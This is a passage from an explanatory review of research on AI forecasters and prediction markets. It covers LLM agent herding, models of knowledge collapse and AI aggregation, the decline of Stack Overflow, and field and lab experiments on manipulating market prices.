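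Correlated errors may also help explain why Metaculus's team of all 274 bots did so badly. If the errors had been independent, the weaker bots' mistakes would have tended to cancel. But correlation alone would only have made the extra bots useless, and they made the team much worse. The weaker bots probably shared errors that the best ones avoided, so once they outnumbered the best ones, the median moved towards their mistakes. In spring, adding bots had begun to hurt once the team grew past about ten.

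### AI agents that follow one another

Begin and colleagues measured how alike AI models are when they answer separately. Agents may also copy one another's choices when they can see them. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues tested this in October with 13 language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). They adapted a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs to download after seeing how popular each song was.

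Each AI agent in turn chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some runs, the agents saw nothing about earlier choices. In others, they saw how many recommendations each song had received, sometimes with the most popular songs listed first. Each run with visible counts used 720 copies of the same model, with different invented ages, backgrounds and musical tastes.

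Seeing the counts changed the agents' choices far more than it had changed people's. By a standard measure, the distribution of choices shifted about nine times as much as in the human experiment when the songs were in random order, and about four times as much when they were in order of popularity. When the songs were ordered by popularity, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted the later ones better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models.

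People also recovered from a bad start more reliably than the AI agents did. In 15 of the 16 human runs, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in the second half. In the AI runs, it moved closer in some and further away in others, and the average change was near zero when the most popular songs came first.

More capable models herded less, and GPT-5's herding was close to the human level when the songs were in order of popularity. This is encouraging for markets that use the best models. But less herding did not ensure that a population corrected its mistakes, and the agents were choosing songs, so none of their choices was strictly right or wrong. The comparison with people is also loose, because the people listened to songs, while the agents read the lyrics of different ones.

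Hashemi and colleagues gave their agents no incentive to be accurate. In a prediction market, an agent can make money by trading against a wrong price, so herding may be weaker there. Each population in the study also consisted of copies of a single model, and a mixture of models might correct its mistakes more often.

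## Models in which accurate AI advice erodes shared knowledge

Prediction markets pay people for what they know, but people also share a lot of knowledge for free. A programmer who fixes an obscure bug may post the solution online, where it mostly benefits strangers. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens over generations when AI advice makes that kind of learning less necessary. In the model, very accurate advice can help everyone at first and later leave people worse off than they were without it.

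### Learning that helps others by accident

Decisions in the model need two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how likely the port is to close, is useful to everybody. Context-specific knowledge, such as which of an importer's containers would spoil in a delay, concerns one person's situation. An importer who spends a day phoning carriers and warehouses learns mostly about their own cargo, but also learns a little about the port, which adds to the town's general knowledge. Importers ignore this benefit to others when deciding how many calls to make, so they make too few even without AI.

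If an AI tells each importer what to do with their own cargo, it replaces what the importer wanted to learn by making calls. Importers then make fewer calls, and the town learns less about the port. General knowledge about the port instead encourages importers to make calls, because knowing which containers would spoil is more useful to someone who also has a good idea of whether the port will close.

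As in the central bank models, precision is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate's error. Let *X* be the precision of general knowledge and *Y* the precision of what a person knows about their own situation. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both estimates are within one unit of the truth. The chance of this is *G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*), where *G* gives the probability that an estimate of a certain precision is that close. A person's effort *e* and the AI's precision τ both add to what the person already knew about their situation:

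*Y* = prior precision + λ*e* + τ.

Effort costs *e*^α/α, and people increase it until the extra cost equals the extra benefit:

*e*^(α − 1) = λ *G*(*X*) *g*(*Y*).

Here *g* is the slope of *G*, which gets flatter as *Y* rises. Better AI advice therefore reduces effort, and more general knowledge increases it. The next generation inherits general knowledge with precision *X*′, where

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *Ke*) + Σ².

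*K* is the amount of general knowledge the community gains per unit of individual effort. It is larger when more people pool what they learn. Σ² measures how much the world changes between generations. These changes make old knowledge less accurate.

### How welfare rises and then collapses

Acemoglu and colleagues did not fit the model to data. The table gives an example with α = 1.1, λ = 40, *K* = 200, Σ² = 0.2 and a prior precision of 1. It shows where the community settles if it starts with plenty of general knowledge. Effort is listed as the precision it adds to a person's knowledge of their own situation, and welfare is the share of good decisions minus the disutility of effort.

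| AI precision | Effort | General knowledge | Tipping point | Good decisions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.0001 | 92% | 0.86 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 0.002 | 92% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.02 | 91% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.18 | 87% | 0.86 |
| 3.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.78 | 77% | 0.77 |
| 3.6 | 0 | 0 | none | 0% | 0 |

At low precision, the effort the AI saves people is worth more than the general knowledge they lose. Welfare peaks when the AI's precision is about 2. Beyond that, there is less effort left to save, and each further loss of general knowledge does more damage because less remains. Above a precision of about 3.55, no positive level of general knowledge is sustainable.

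Below that threshold, general knowledge has two stable levels, the one in the table and zero. If it falls below the tipping point between them, people learn too little to maintain it and it shrinks to zero. A better AI raises the tipping point, so a smaller shock can start the decline.

A harmful AI can produce excellent results at first, so a trial lasting only one generation could favor adopting it. Suppose an AI with precision 4 arrives when general knowledge is at its original level. The first generation makes good decisions 93% of the time with almost no effort, and its welfare is higher than any in the table. The share of good decisions then falls to 85%, 79%, 73% and 68% over the next four generations.

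The AI's advice never gets worse in these equations. People in the collapsed community still know their own situations very well, but they can't use that knowledge because they no longer understand anything else. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) treats declining AI accuracy as the theory's most distinctive prediction. Accuracy may well decline if AI systems learn from what people publish, but the collapse in the basic model doesn't depend on it.

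### How strongly people must respond

The tipping point exists only if people respond very strongly to incentives. When general knowledge, *X*, is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). If α is below 1.25, that power is greater than 2, so as *X* shrinks, the effort people choose falls faster than the effort needed, and knowledge disappears. If α is above 1.25, general knowledge eventually grows back as long as any of it remains.

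An α of 1.25 corresponds to an elasticity of 4, which means that halving the reward for effort cuts effort to one-sixteenth. Both this and the elasticity of 10 assumed in the example above are extreme. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured this elasticity for AI advice and that it probably varies by occupation. Doctors and lawyers must train for years to get a licence and remain liable for their mistakes, so they can't simply stop learning when an AI gives good answers.

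When the response is weaker, with α above 1.25, there is no tipping point, but general knowledge still declines as the AI improves, and welfare approaches zero if the AI's accuracy rises without limit. The decline is gradual, though, and a community that later restricted its AI would recover.

### Deliberately limiting the AI

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who can add random noise to the AI's advice. In the example, adding noise as large as the AI's own error would reduce its precision from 4 to the best level, 2. If general knowledge had already fallen below the tipping point for an AI with precision 2, the regulator would first have to withhold the advice completely until people had rebuilt that knowledge.

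MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes both phases as necessary in general. According to the original paper, the first phase is unnecessary if enough knowledge remains. In the example, the regulator would need to withhold the advice only if *X* had fallen below about 0.02, by which time people would judge the general situation correctly 11% of the time.

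A regulator who doesn't know the right cap should probably err on the low side. Capping the AI at 1 instead of 2 lowers welfare by less than 0.01, while letting it reach 3.6 eventually eliminates welfare entirely. But the cap harms people immediately, since the first generation's welfare would be about 0.90 with it and 0.93 without it. In medicine, that difference could mean preventable deaths.

Kallel and El Louadi think such a cap is politically infeasible because no developer wants to sell a worse product and countries that lead in AI have little reason to agree to an international limit. They think limits within particular professions are more realistic, since some professions already restrict how people may give advice.

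### Why better pooling helps

Pooling more of what people learn raises welfare in the basic model and makes collapse less likely. It gives everyone more general knowledge, which also makes their own effort more worthwhile. In the example, doubling the number of people who pool their knowledge, *K*, raises the AI precision that causes collapse from 3.55 to 3.7, and a tenfold increase raises it to about 4.0. The gains are small because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of *K*.

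In one extension, the AI also helps pool information, combining more people's contributions as it becomes more accurate. General knowledge still vanishes as accuracy rises unless pooling grows extremely fast. With the example's α, it is guaranteed to vanish if each additional unit of precision multiplies the AI's contribution to pooling by less than about 148.

In Amador and Weill's model, a public forecast could leave everyone knowing less, which seems to contradict the claim that sharing more general knowledge helps. The results differ because their households learn from prices, which reveal less when people rely less on private information. In the model behind the claim, whatever a person learns reaches the pool automatically. That would not happen on a forecasting site where people copy the AI before reporting, however many people used it.

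### AI and people who keep contributing

The collapse to zero depends on the assumption that general knowledge comes only from people trying to solve their own problems. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this by letting AI generate some of it. They have in mind fields where a computer can check the results, such as games and formal proofs. If the AI adds *s* units of precision per generation, the equation becomes

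1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *Ke* + *s*) + Σ².

General knowledge then never reaches zero, although it still falls as personal advice improves. In the example, even a small contribution from the AI makes a large difference. Without AI, people add about 17 units per generation. If an AI with precision 4 nearly eliminates people's effort but adds 0.5 units itself (3% of the original amount), people make good decisions about 75% of the time instead of never. If it adds 2.2 units (13%), they are as well off as without AI.

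Kallel and El Louadi think the model's weakest point is its assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures as general knowledge that AI has already produced. AI might also help people share more, for example by turning a programmer's one-off fix into a clear public guide.

For forecasting, *s* depends on whether the AI can collect new evidence, such as readings from sensors at the docks, or only find facts that somebody has already recorded.

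People can also make such a contribution. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is identical, lives for one period and learns only for personal benefit. Real communities include older experts who teach and correct others because they care about their students or their reputation, and AI advice doesn't remove those motives. In the equation, these experts' work has the same effect as *s*, so even a few of them would prevent complete collapse.

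But experts start as beginners, and if AI removes beginners' reasons to learn, there may eventually be nobody to replace today's experts. Robbins assumes that experts' contribution is a stable feature of human populations, and that assumption seems safer over one generation than over five.

People might also notice when the AI fails them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, in which being able to copy others with little effort brings a population no lasting benefit because too few people keep learning for themselves. Adding an AI did not remove the paradox, but letting people relearn a skill after a failed copy did. This remedy works only if people can recognise the failure. They learn within a week that a forecast about the port was wrong, but they may never find out what missing evidence would have corrected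 it.

### When somebody pays for general knowledge

In the collapse model, nobody earns anything for adding to general knowledge, and people who know less about the port have less reason to study their own cargo. A prediction market pays the clerk for adding to general knowledge, so a trip to the docks becomes more profitable when knowledge is scarce and uncertainty is greater. This is the self-correcting force in Grossman and Stiglitz's argument.

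A public AI forecast also differs from the personal advice in the model. A forecast that the port will probably close is general knowledge, so in this model it would encourage importers to learn more about their own cargo. In the market models, the same forecast would reduce the profit from investigating the port. Both could happen at once, with importers learning more about their containers and less about the strike.

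The collapse model therefore fits unpaid sharing better than paid forecasting. It may still apply to much of the information that forecasts depend on, since the nurse and the reporter do not learn things in order to trade. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer is more pessimistic about current markets, arguing that they reward predictions about particular people and situations but pay too little for checking claims and building common knowledge. A sponsored market on the port would address part of this problem, but only if somebody wanted the answer enough to pay for it.

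### What happened to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions, is the main real-world example in this debate. The number of questions asked each month fell more than 99%, from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). AI can't explain all of the decline, because it began around 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* notes.

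Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, tried to allow for the earlier trend. They studied about 2.3 million questions on 30 programming languages from November 2020 to November 2025. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, the number of questions was about 80% below the level projected from the pre-launch trend.

Easy questions disappeared fastest. Among questions about Python, basic ones fell from 33% to about 7% of the total, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Much of this decline may be harmless, because a public answer to a beginner's question adds little if an AI can already answer it correctly. But if Python questions fell by the same 80%, the number of advanced ones was still about 28% below trend.

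Losing easy questions could matter later if people become experts by answering them. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research that newer users account for most of the decline and that experienced contributors have stayed active, which supports Robbins for now. But on the smaller Ethereum Stack Exchange, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from about 3 to 13 hours, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). However, that site lost most of its experts' help before AI assistants arrived, as its top-rated users' share of accepted answers had already dropped from 54% in 2020 to 11% in 2022.

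Other sites show no such collapse. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 advice communities on Reddit with 90 hobby communities, where AI is a poor substitute for other people. In the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts increased too little to hide declines as large as those earlier studies reported.

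They also ran the same comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found apparent effects as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of communities were already growing or shrinking at different rates. In their own data, posts in communities for casual curiosity fell by 18%, about the rate at which those communities had been shrinking for years. These existing trends are a good reason to distrust small estimated effects. They explain an 80% gap on Stack Overflow less convincingly, though extending any trend for three years is risky.

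The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker than the collapse paper suggests. Acemoglu and colleagues say that people read and write articles less in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. The study they cite, *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), found that views and edits changed little for new articles that resembled ChatGPT's output and rose for articles that did not. The decline was therefore relative. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports a slight fall in page views in some scientific categories during 2024 but does not establish that AI caused it.

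None of these figures directly measures how much people know. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats and company websites. In that case, they would still be learning, but outsiders could not see the results.

### An AI that retrains on opinions it has shaped

People's public opinions can also become less useful to an AI when they come partly from the AI itself. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues studied this problem in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), holding the amount of private information fixed. Each person starts with one equally reliable estimate and then repeatedly averages it with other people's current beliefs. An AI does the same with the beliefs of the whole population.

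If *p*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s belief at time *t* and *a*(*t*) is the AI's answer, then

*a*(*t* + 1) = ρ*a*(*t*) + (1 − ρ) × (weighted average of people's beliefs),

*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) × (average belief of the people *i* listens to) + βᵢ*a*(*t*).

A low ρ means the AI updates quickly, and βᵢ is how much person *i* relies on it. Everyone eventually agrees, and the question is how closely the final belief matches the plain average of the original estimates.

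Suppose a town has 200 inland residents and 100 dockside residents, so the inland estimates should get two-thirds of the weight in the final belief. But inland residents give 8/9 of the weight to their own group, and dockside residents give 2/3 to theirs. Without an AI, the inland estimates end up with 75% of the weight.

The next case adds an AI that gives the inland group two-thirds of the weight in its training data, in line with the group's size. The table shows the final weight of the inland estimates for a fast AI (ρ = 0.1) and a slow one (ρ = 0.9). A group that relies heavily on the AI gives it 90% of the weight, and the other group gives it 10%.

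| Who relies on the AI | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with 20% of the weight | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Dockside residents, heavily | 76.6% | 70.4% |
| Inland residents, heavily | 64.6% | 66.1% |

The slow AI improves on 75% in every row. It starts from people's original estimates and retains much of that information as their beliefs change. The fast AI soon replaces those estimates with current opinion, which inland residents already dominate. If dockside residents then follow the fast AI, they lose even more influence, and the town does worse than it would with no AI.

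Changing the training weights can improve one case but worsen another. If the fast AI gives each group half the weight, the inland estimates' share falls from 76.6% to 69.5% when dockside residents rely on it. But when inland residents rely on it, the share falls from 75% to 54.9%, which is further from two-thirds. A weight of 60% for the inland group would improve both cases.

No such compromise exists for a fast AI over a wide enough range of conditions. Acemoglu and colleagues considered every possible pattern of reliance and a range of levels of segregation between the groups. They proved that when ρ is below a threshold, essentially no choice of training weights improves on having no AI in all those conditions, while above the threshold a range of weights does.

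This is a demanding test, since a developer who knew roughly who was using the AI could adjust for it. The people in the model also never notice that the AI is repeating their own opinions. Neither they nor the AI ever see an outcome that could correct them, whereas a forecasting AI can learn from whether ports closed. The danger is greater for questions that take decades to settle, or for an AI that treats a market price as independent evidence after traders have copied its forecast.

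Retraining can damage the AI as well. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model AI systems that get worse as more of their training data comes from earlier AI systems. In their model, each person still gains by using the AI, but widespread use can leave everyone worse off.

### One global AI or several local ones

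Acemoglu and colleagues suggest instead using several AIs, each trained on the people with first-hand knowledge of one topic. Suppose that in a town, only inland residents know anything about road traffic and only dockside residents about the port. People who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero, and others unwisely average that belief into their own. If the true value for each topic is 100, the town without AI settles on 75 for traffic and 25 for the port.

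In one case, each topic has its own AI, which gets 30% of the weight from the informed group and 10% from the other. If both AIs update at a moderate speed (ρ = 0.5), the town settles on about 87 for traffic and 54 for the port. With a single AI that uses the same two-thirds inland weighting for both topics and gets 20% of the weight from everyone, the results are about 71 and 29.

The general proof is simple in this two-group case. With one set of weights for both topics, the inland and dockside groups' shares of influence add up to 100, so the final beliefs on the two topics do too, with or without the global AI. Local AIs raise both beliefs above their levels without AI, which brings the total above 100. The global AI must therefore do worse than the local ones on at least one topic.

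The result depends on what "global" means. A single company's AI could give more weight to dockside residents on questions about the port and to inland residents on questions about traffic, which would make it a set of local AIs in this model. The difficulty is knowing whom to trust on each question. A forecasting system can learn this from people's track records if it keeps them by topic, but the nurse may have no track record when the first crane operators fall ill.

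## Experiments that tried to manipulate prediction markets

In a prediction market, manipulation means trading to move a price away from what the trader believes, usually to influence people who read it. Suppose the price in the port town puts the chance of closure at 94%, which is what the evidence supports. A shipping company that wants to keep its customers calm sells contracts until the price falls to 60%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule with *b* at 100 dollars, the company should expect to lose about $31, and anyone who moves the price back to 94% should expect to gain the same amount.

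Unlike a poll, a market therefore pays people to undo manipulation. Several researchers have tested whether traders actually do this by manipulating markets themselves.

### Bets that other traders undid

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelled them. The bets visibly moved the odds, compared with the odds on similar horses he had not bet on. They also tended slightly to attract other people's money, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant.

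Racetrack bettors had good reason to ignore a large early bet. The payout on a horse shrinks as more people back it, so someone with inside information would do better to wait until just before the race. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, point out that this does not apply to political markets, where the payout is fixed when a trader buys. An informed trader has no reason to wait, so other traders are more likely to take an early bet seriously.

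Rhode and Strumpf report an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets before the 2000 US presidential election. One of them made 11 large trades over about 100 days, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of the market's volume, and took place late in the evening, when few people were watching and nobody could easily check for news.

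The experimenter's trades raised prices by an average of 4% in the first half hour. Half of that rise disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. The experiment used two linked markets, one on who would get the most votes and one on the parties' vote shares. Real news about a candidate should usually move both. When the experimenter traded in only one, the other hardly moved, which suggests that other traders did not mistake the trade for news. When the experimenter traded in both at once, as an insider probably would, the effect lasted about a day.

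The later trades also lasted longer than the early ones, although more money was in the market by then. But with only 11 trades, differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

The same study covers the election betting that flourished in New York from 1880 to 1944. In 1916 people bet $158 million in year-2000 dollars, and party officials bet openly. Rhode and Strumpf searched newspapers for alleged cases of manipulation and found 19. Prices typically moved by a few points and returned within days. When state and city races were included, however, prices were still somewhat high five days after alleged Democratic attacks. These cases are weaker evidence than the experiment, because some of the accused may have been trading on real news.

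### Paid manipulators in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers know who the manipulators are and what the asset is worth. Hanson, Oprea and Porter published an early experiment of this kind in 2006. The asset could pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay, and the other half knew the other amount it would not pay, so together they had enough information to identify the right one. In some markets, the researchers paid certain traders a bonus that rose with the median price.

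In one experiment, some traders had a reason to push the price up, but prices were no less accurate than without them. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports the explanation that the other traders allowed for the manipulation because they knew its direction.

In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added people who watched the market without trading and guessed what the asset was worth. Some traders earned a bonus for each observer who guessed a particular value, which the researchers chose without regard to the asset's true value. These traders tried to move prices, but they did not make the observers less accurate, and the observers still did better than chance.

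In both experiments, the manipulators bore their own trading losses, and each could leave the expensive trades to the others because all of them gained if any one succeeded. A real manipulator with a lot at stake might try much harder.

### How a manipulator can make a price more accurate

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argued that manipulators can make a market more accurate. Like the importer who buys port contracts as insurance, a manipulator tends to lose money to informed traders. The chance to win that money leads more people to look for accurate information.

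Hanson and Oprea adapted a type of model the economist Albert Kyle introduced. In a simple version, each informed trader has paid to learn exactly what a contract is worth. Other people's orders are random, and a dealer sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders. The table gives each informed trader's expected profit, scaled so that a lone informed trader makes $50. The second column shows how much of the original uncertainty, measured as average squared error, remains once the price is known.

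| Informed traders | Uncertainty left | Profit each | Profit each if random orders are twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $50 | $100 |
| 2 | 33% | $24 | $47 |
| 3 | 25% | $14 | $29 |
| 4 | 20% | $10 | $20 |
| 5 | 17% | $7 | $15 |

Suppose it costs $19 to become informed. With ordinary random orders, two people find this worthwhile, and the price leaves 33% of the uncertainty unresolved. If a manipulator makes the uninformed orders twice as large, four people find it worthwhile, and the price leaves only 20% unresolved. In this model, the extra noise does not itself make the price less accurate, because informed traders trade proportionately more in response.

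The manipulator's orders count as random only if others can't predict them. If everyone knows that the shipping company always wants the port price 10 points lower, they can correct for it. In Hanson and Oprea's model, the average price that a manipulator aims for therefore has no effect on accuracy. Uncertainty about the aim raises accuracy, because informed traders can profit from it. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* predicts that a real-money market open to almost anyone will become more accurate as more rich interests are known to want to manipulate it.

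Traders will correct a manipulated price only if they can find out the truth for less than they would earn from it and have enough money to trade against the manipulator. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004) assumes that traders do not mind risk, but someone with $500 may be unwilling to stake it all against a manipulator with $1 million. Traders must also suspect that manipulation is possible. If the residents think a price of 60% reflects somebody's superior knowledge, they see no profit in going to the docks to check it.

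### Small pushes in 817 markets

The largest experiment so far was less reassuring than the Iowa one. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, traded in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users create their own markets on subjects such as elections, wars and AI. Users traded in the site's own currency, which they could donate to charity at 100 units to the dollar but could not withdraw. The site's prices were nevertheless well calibrated.

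Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. In the first, they bought "yes" contracts until the price rose by 5 percentage points. In the second, they bought "no" contracts until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. This created a 10-point gap between the "yes" and "no" groups, which would have disappeared if other traders had corrected the prices completely.

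| Time since the trade | Gap between the groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 points. The estimate includes 46 markets whose questions had already been settled, where a past trade could no longer affect the price. Among the other 771 markets, the gap was 5.9 points. Most of the first month's correction came in the first week, so a few more days would not have been enough to remove the gap.

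Random assignment makes it unlikely that real news caused the gap. Rasooly and Rozzi had also preregistered the comparison and the rules for choosing markets in *Experimental evidence on price manipulability* (2023), but they added the 60-day measurement after seeing how strong the 30-day result was.

The pushes were small, however. If a price is calibrated, moving it by 3.75 points, half of the gap after a week, raises its expected Brier score by only about 0.0014. An error that small would change few decisions. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the pushes may have worked because they were small, so the new prices still looked plausible. A sudden move of 30 points might have attracted more suspicion.

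Correcting the prices also paid almost nothing. To keep the experiment affordable, Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that would have cost more than 200 units ($2) to move by 5 points. At a price near 50%, someone who fully reversed such a trade could expect to gain only about 10 cents. Manifold users also care about their rankings, and many automated traders search the site for mispriced markets, so correction did not depend on the 10 cents alone. But the result fits the market models, in which people don't do research that costs more than it earns.

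### Why the prices did not fully return

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the lasting effect with a model of traders who disagree and dislike risk. Their basic simulation has 11 traders, who estimate an event's probability at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The price settles at 50%. An outsider then buys contracts until the price reaches 55%.

The other traders now want to hold fewer "yes" contracts or more "no" contracts, and their trades push the price down. But the outsider keeps the contracts, and the others limit how much they risk betting the other way. The price ends up at about 53%, so their trades reverse 40% of the increase the outsider caused.

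The effect is stronger if traders also learn from the price. Suppose a trader's own estimate is 40% and the price is 55%. With a learning rate of 0, the estimate stays at 40%. With a rate of 0.6, it becomes 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 40%, or 49%. With a rate of 1, it becomes 55%, the same as the price.

| Learning rate | Share of the push eventually undone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 33% |
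| 0.6 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 16% |
| 1 | 0% |

The last row is closest to a market with a dominant forecaster. If everyone takes the price as the best available estimate, nobody sees anything to correct, so the manipulated price persists.

More traders help because together they can take on more risk. Without learning, 61 traders undo 82% of the push. Prior agreement also helps somewhat. If all 11 traders start from an estimate of 50%, they undo 52%.

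The experiment's results were consistent with these predictions. The table shows the gap after a week for different kinds of market. For the last four features, Rasooly and Rozzi split the markets at roughly the middle value.

| Feature | Gap where present or high | Gap where absent or low | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question also on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 0.096 |
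| Trading in the previous day | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.041 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points | 0.071 |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.191 |

The Metaculus row is the most relevant to an AI forecaster. Traders who could compare the price with a separate forecast had less reason to trust the price, and they reversed 47% of the price manipulation within a week, compared with 23% in other markets. An independent AI forecast might protect a market in the same way. But only 9% of the markets had a matching Metaculus question, and these markets may have differed in other ways. The evidence for each feature is modest, although all five differences are in the direction the model predicts.

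Markets with more traders were harder to move, but in the quarter with the most traders (an average of 56 per market when the experiment began), the gap was still 6.3 points after a week.

In September 2024, Manifold announced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars at about one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi used 110 of these markets to test manipulation with real money. They moved prices up by 4 points in some and down by 4 points in others, which created an 8-point gap between the two groups. The gap fell to 5.9 points after one day and 4.6 after six. They could not follow every market for the planned week because Manifold suspended trading in most of them in February 2025.

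Traders in the follow-up undid 42% of the push in six days, which was faster than in the main experiment. The money could explain this, but these markets were also busier. Among markets where somebody had traded in the previous day, traders undid 51% of the push in the main experiment and 43% in the follow-up. The average trade in the follow-up cost only $15.72, so reversing one would still have earned less than a dollar at a typical price.

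It is unclear what would happen in a market worth millions. The profit from correcting a wrong price would be much larger, and professional traders would be watching. But Rasooly and Rozzi point out that fewer people could afford to trade against a large manipulation, and that other traders might mistake an expensive trade for a sign of real information. Rasooly and Rozzi also made only one trade in each market, while a determined manipulator could keep trading or leave persuasive comments.

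The Iowa result does not necessarily conflict with theirs. All the traders in the Iowa market could check the price against an outside estimate, the national polls, and about a thousand people were trading on one election. The Iowa experiment was also too small to detect a modest effect after a month or two.

### A manipulator who does not care about losses

Deck and colleagues designed a laboratory market to give manipulators the best possible chance. An asset was worth either 100 or nothing. Each of eight traders had a private signal that was right two times in three. If six of the signals indicated 100, someone who could see all eight would have put the probability of that value at 94%. Other participants watched the trading and divided a budget between the two outcomes, which showed how confident they were.

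The manipulators knew the true value and had plenty of money. Their trading gains and losses did not affect their pay, which depended only on how much the observers invested in the wrong outcome. Deck and colleagues compared them to a wealthy terrorist who wants to mislead the authorities regardless of the cost.

These manipulators stopped the market from pooling information and misled the people who relied on it. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) describes the prices as completely uninformative. Inexperienced observers did worse than if they had ignored the market, because their forecasts tended to point away from the truth.

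The prices at which people offered to buy and sell remained informative, even though the prices of completed trades did not. An observer who looked at all the open offers could therefore have learned something that readers of a newspaper reporting only the latest price would miss.

Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each version, so the result may depend on the particular participants. But the result does show that the experiments with reassuring results relied on manipulators who cared about their losses. A government or the owner of a very profitable business might be willing to lose a few million dollars to change a decision.

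### Good prices that managers ignored

Manipulation can also do harm by making people distrust accurate prices. Choo and colleagues tested this in 196 experimental markets with student traders. In each, eight traders bought and sold three assets, only one of which would pay anything. Four traders knew that one of the assets was worthless, and the other four knew that a second one was.

Four more participants, the managers, saw only the prices and voted on what to do. Each earned 400 points if the group chose the policy that matched the valuable asset and lost 400 if it chose one of the other two. They could also vote to keep things as they were, for a guaranteed 100 points. A manager who cared only about the average payoff should have voted for a policy if it had more than a 62.5% chance of being right.

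In some markets, two traders were manipulators, who earned 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half of the sessions, everyone knew whether manipulators were present, while in the others people knew only that there was a 50% chance that they were.

| | No manipulators, and everyone knew | No manipulators, but people suspected them | Manipulators, and everyone knew | Manipulators, and people suspected them |
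|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price identified the valuable asset | 93% | 95% | 75% | 68% |
| Managers' votes that followed the highest price | 89% | 76% | 59% | 58% |
| Groups that chose the right policy | 93% | 76% | 59% | 43% |

The second column shows the effect of suspicion alone. Prices were as good a guide as when everyone knew there were no manipulators, but managers followed them less often. Always voting for the policy with the highest price would have earned them an average of 374 points, while their actual votes would have earned 237, or 37% less. The fall in correct group decisions, from 93% to 76%, is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065), but the rise in votes for the safe option is significant (p = 0.045).

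When manipulators were present, the prices still contained useful information. The market's favorite was correct in 25 of the 28 markets where its price was at least four times the next highest. But the managers often voted for a policy that the market ranked lower, and on average they would have done better by always choosing the safe option. Voting against the market was riskier than following it, so caution does not explain their choices. Their decisions did not noticeably improve over 14 rounds.

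Knowledge Problem's *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market's Friend* warns that when manipulation is possible, any price might misrepresent what traders believe. The post still concludes that manipulators help prediction markets in the long run by subsidising informed traders. In Choo and colleagues' experiment, however, the possibility of manipulation did damage even when there was no manipulator to provide that subsidy.

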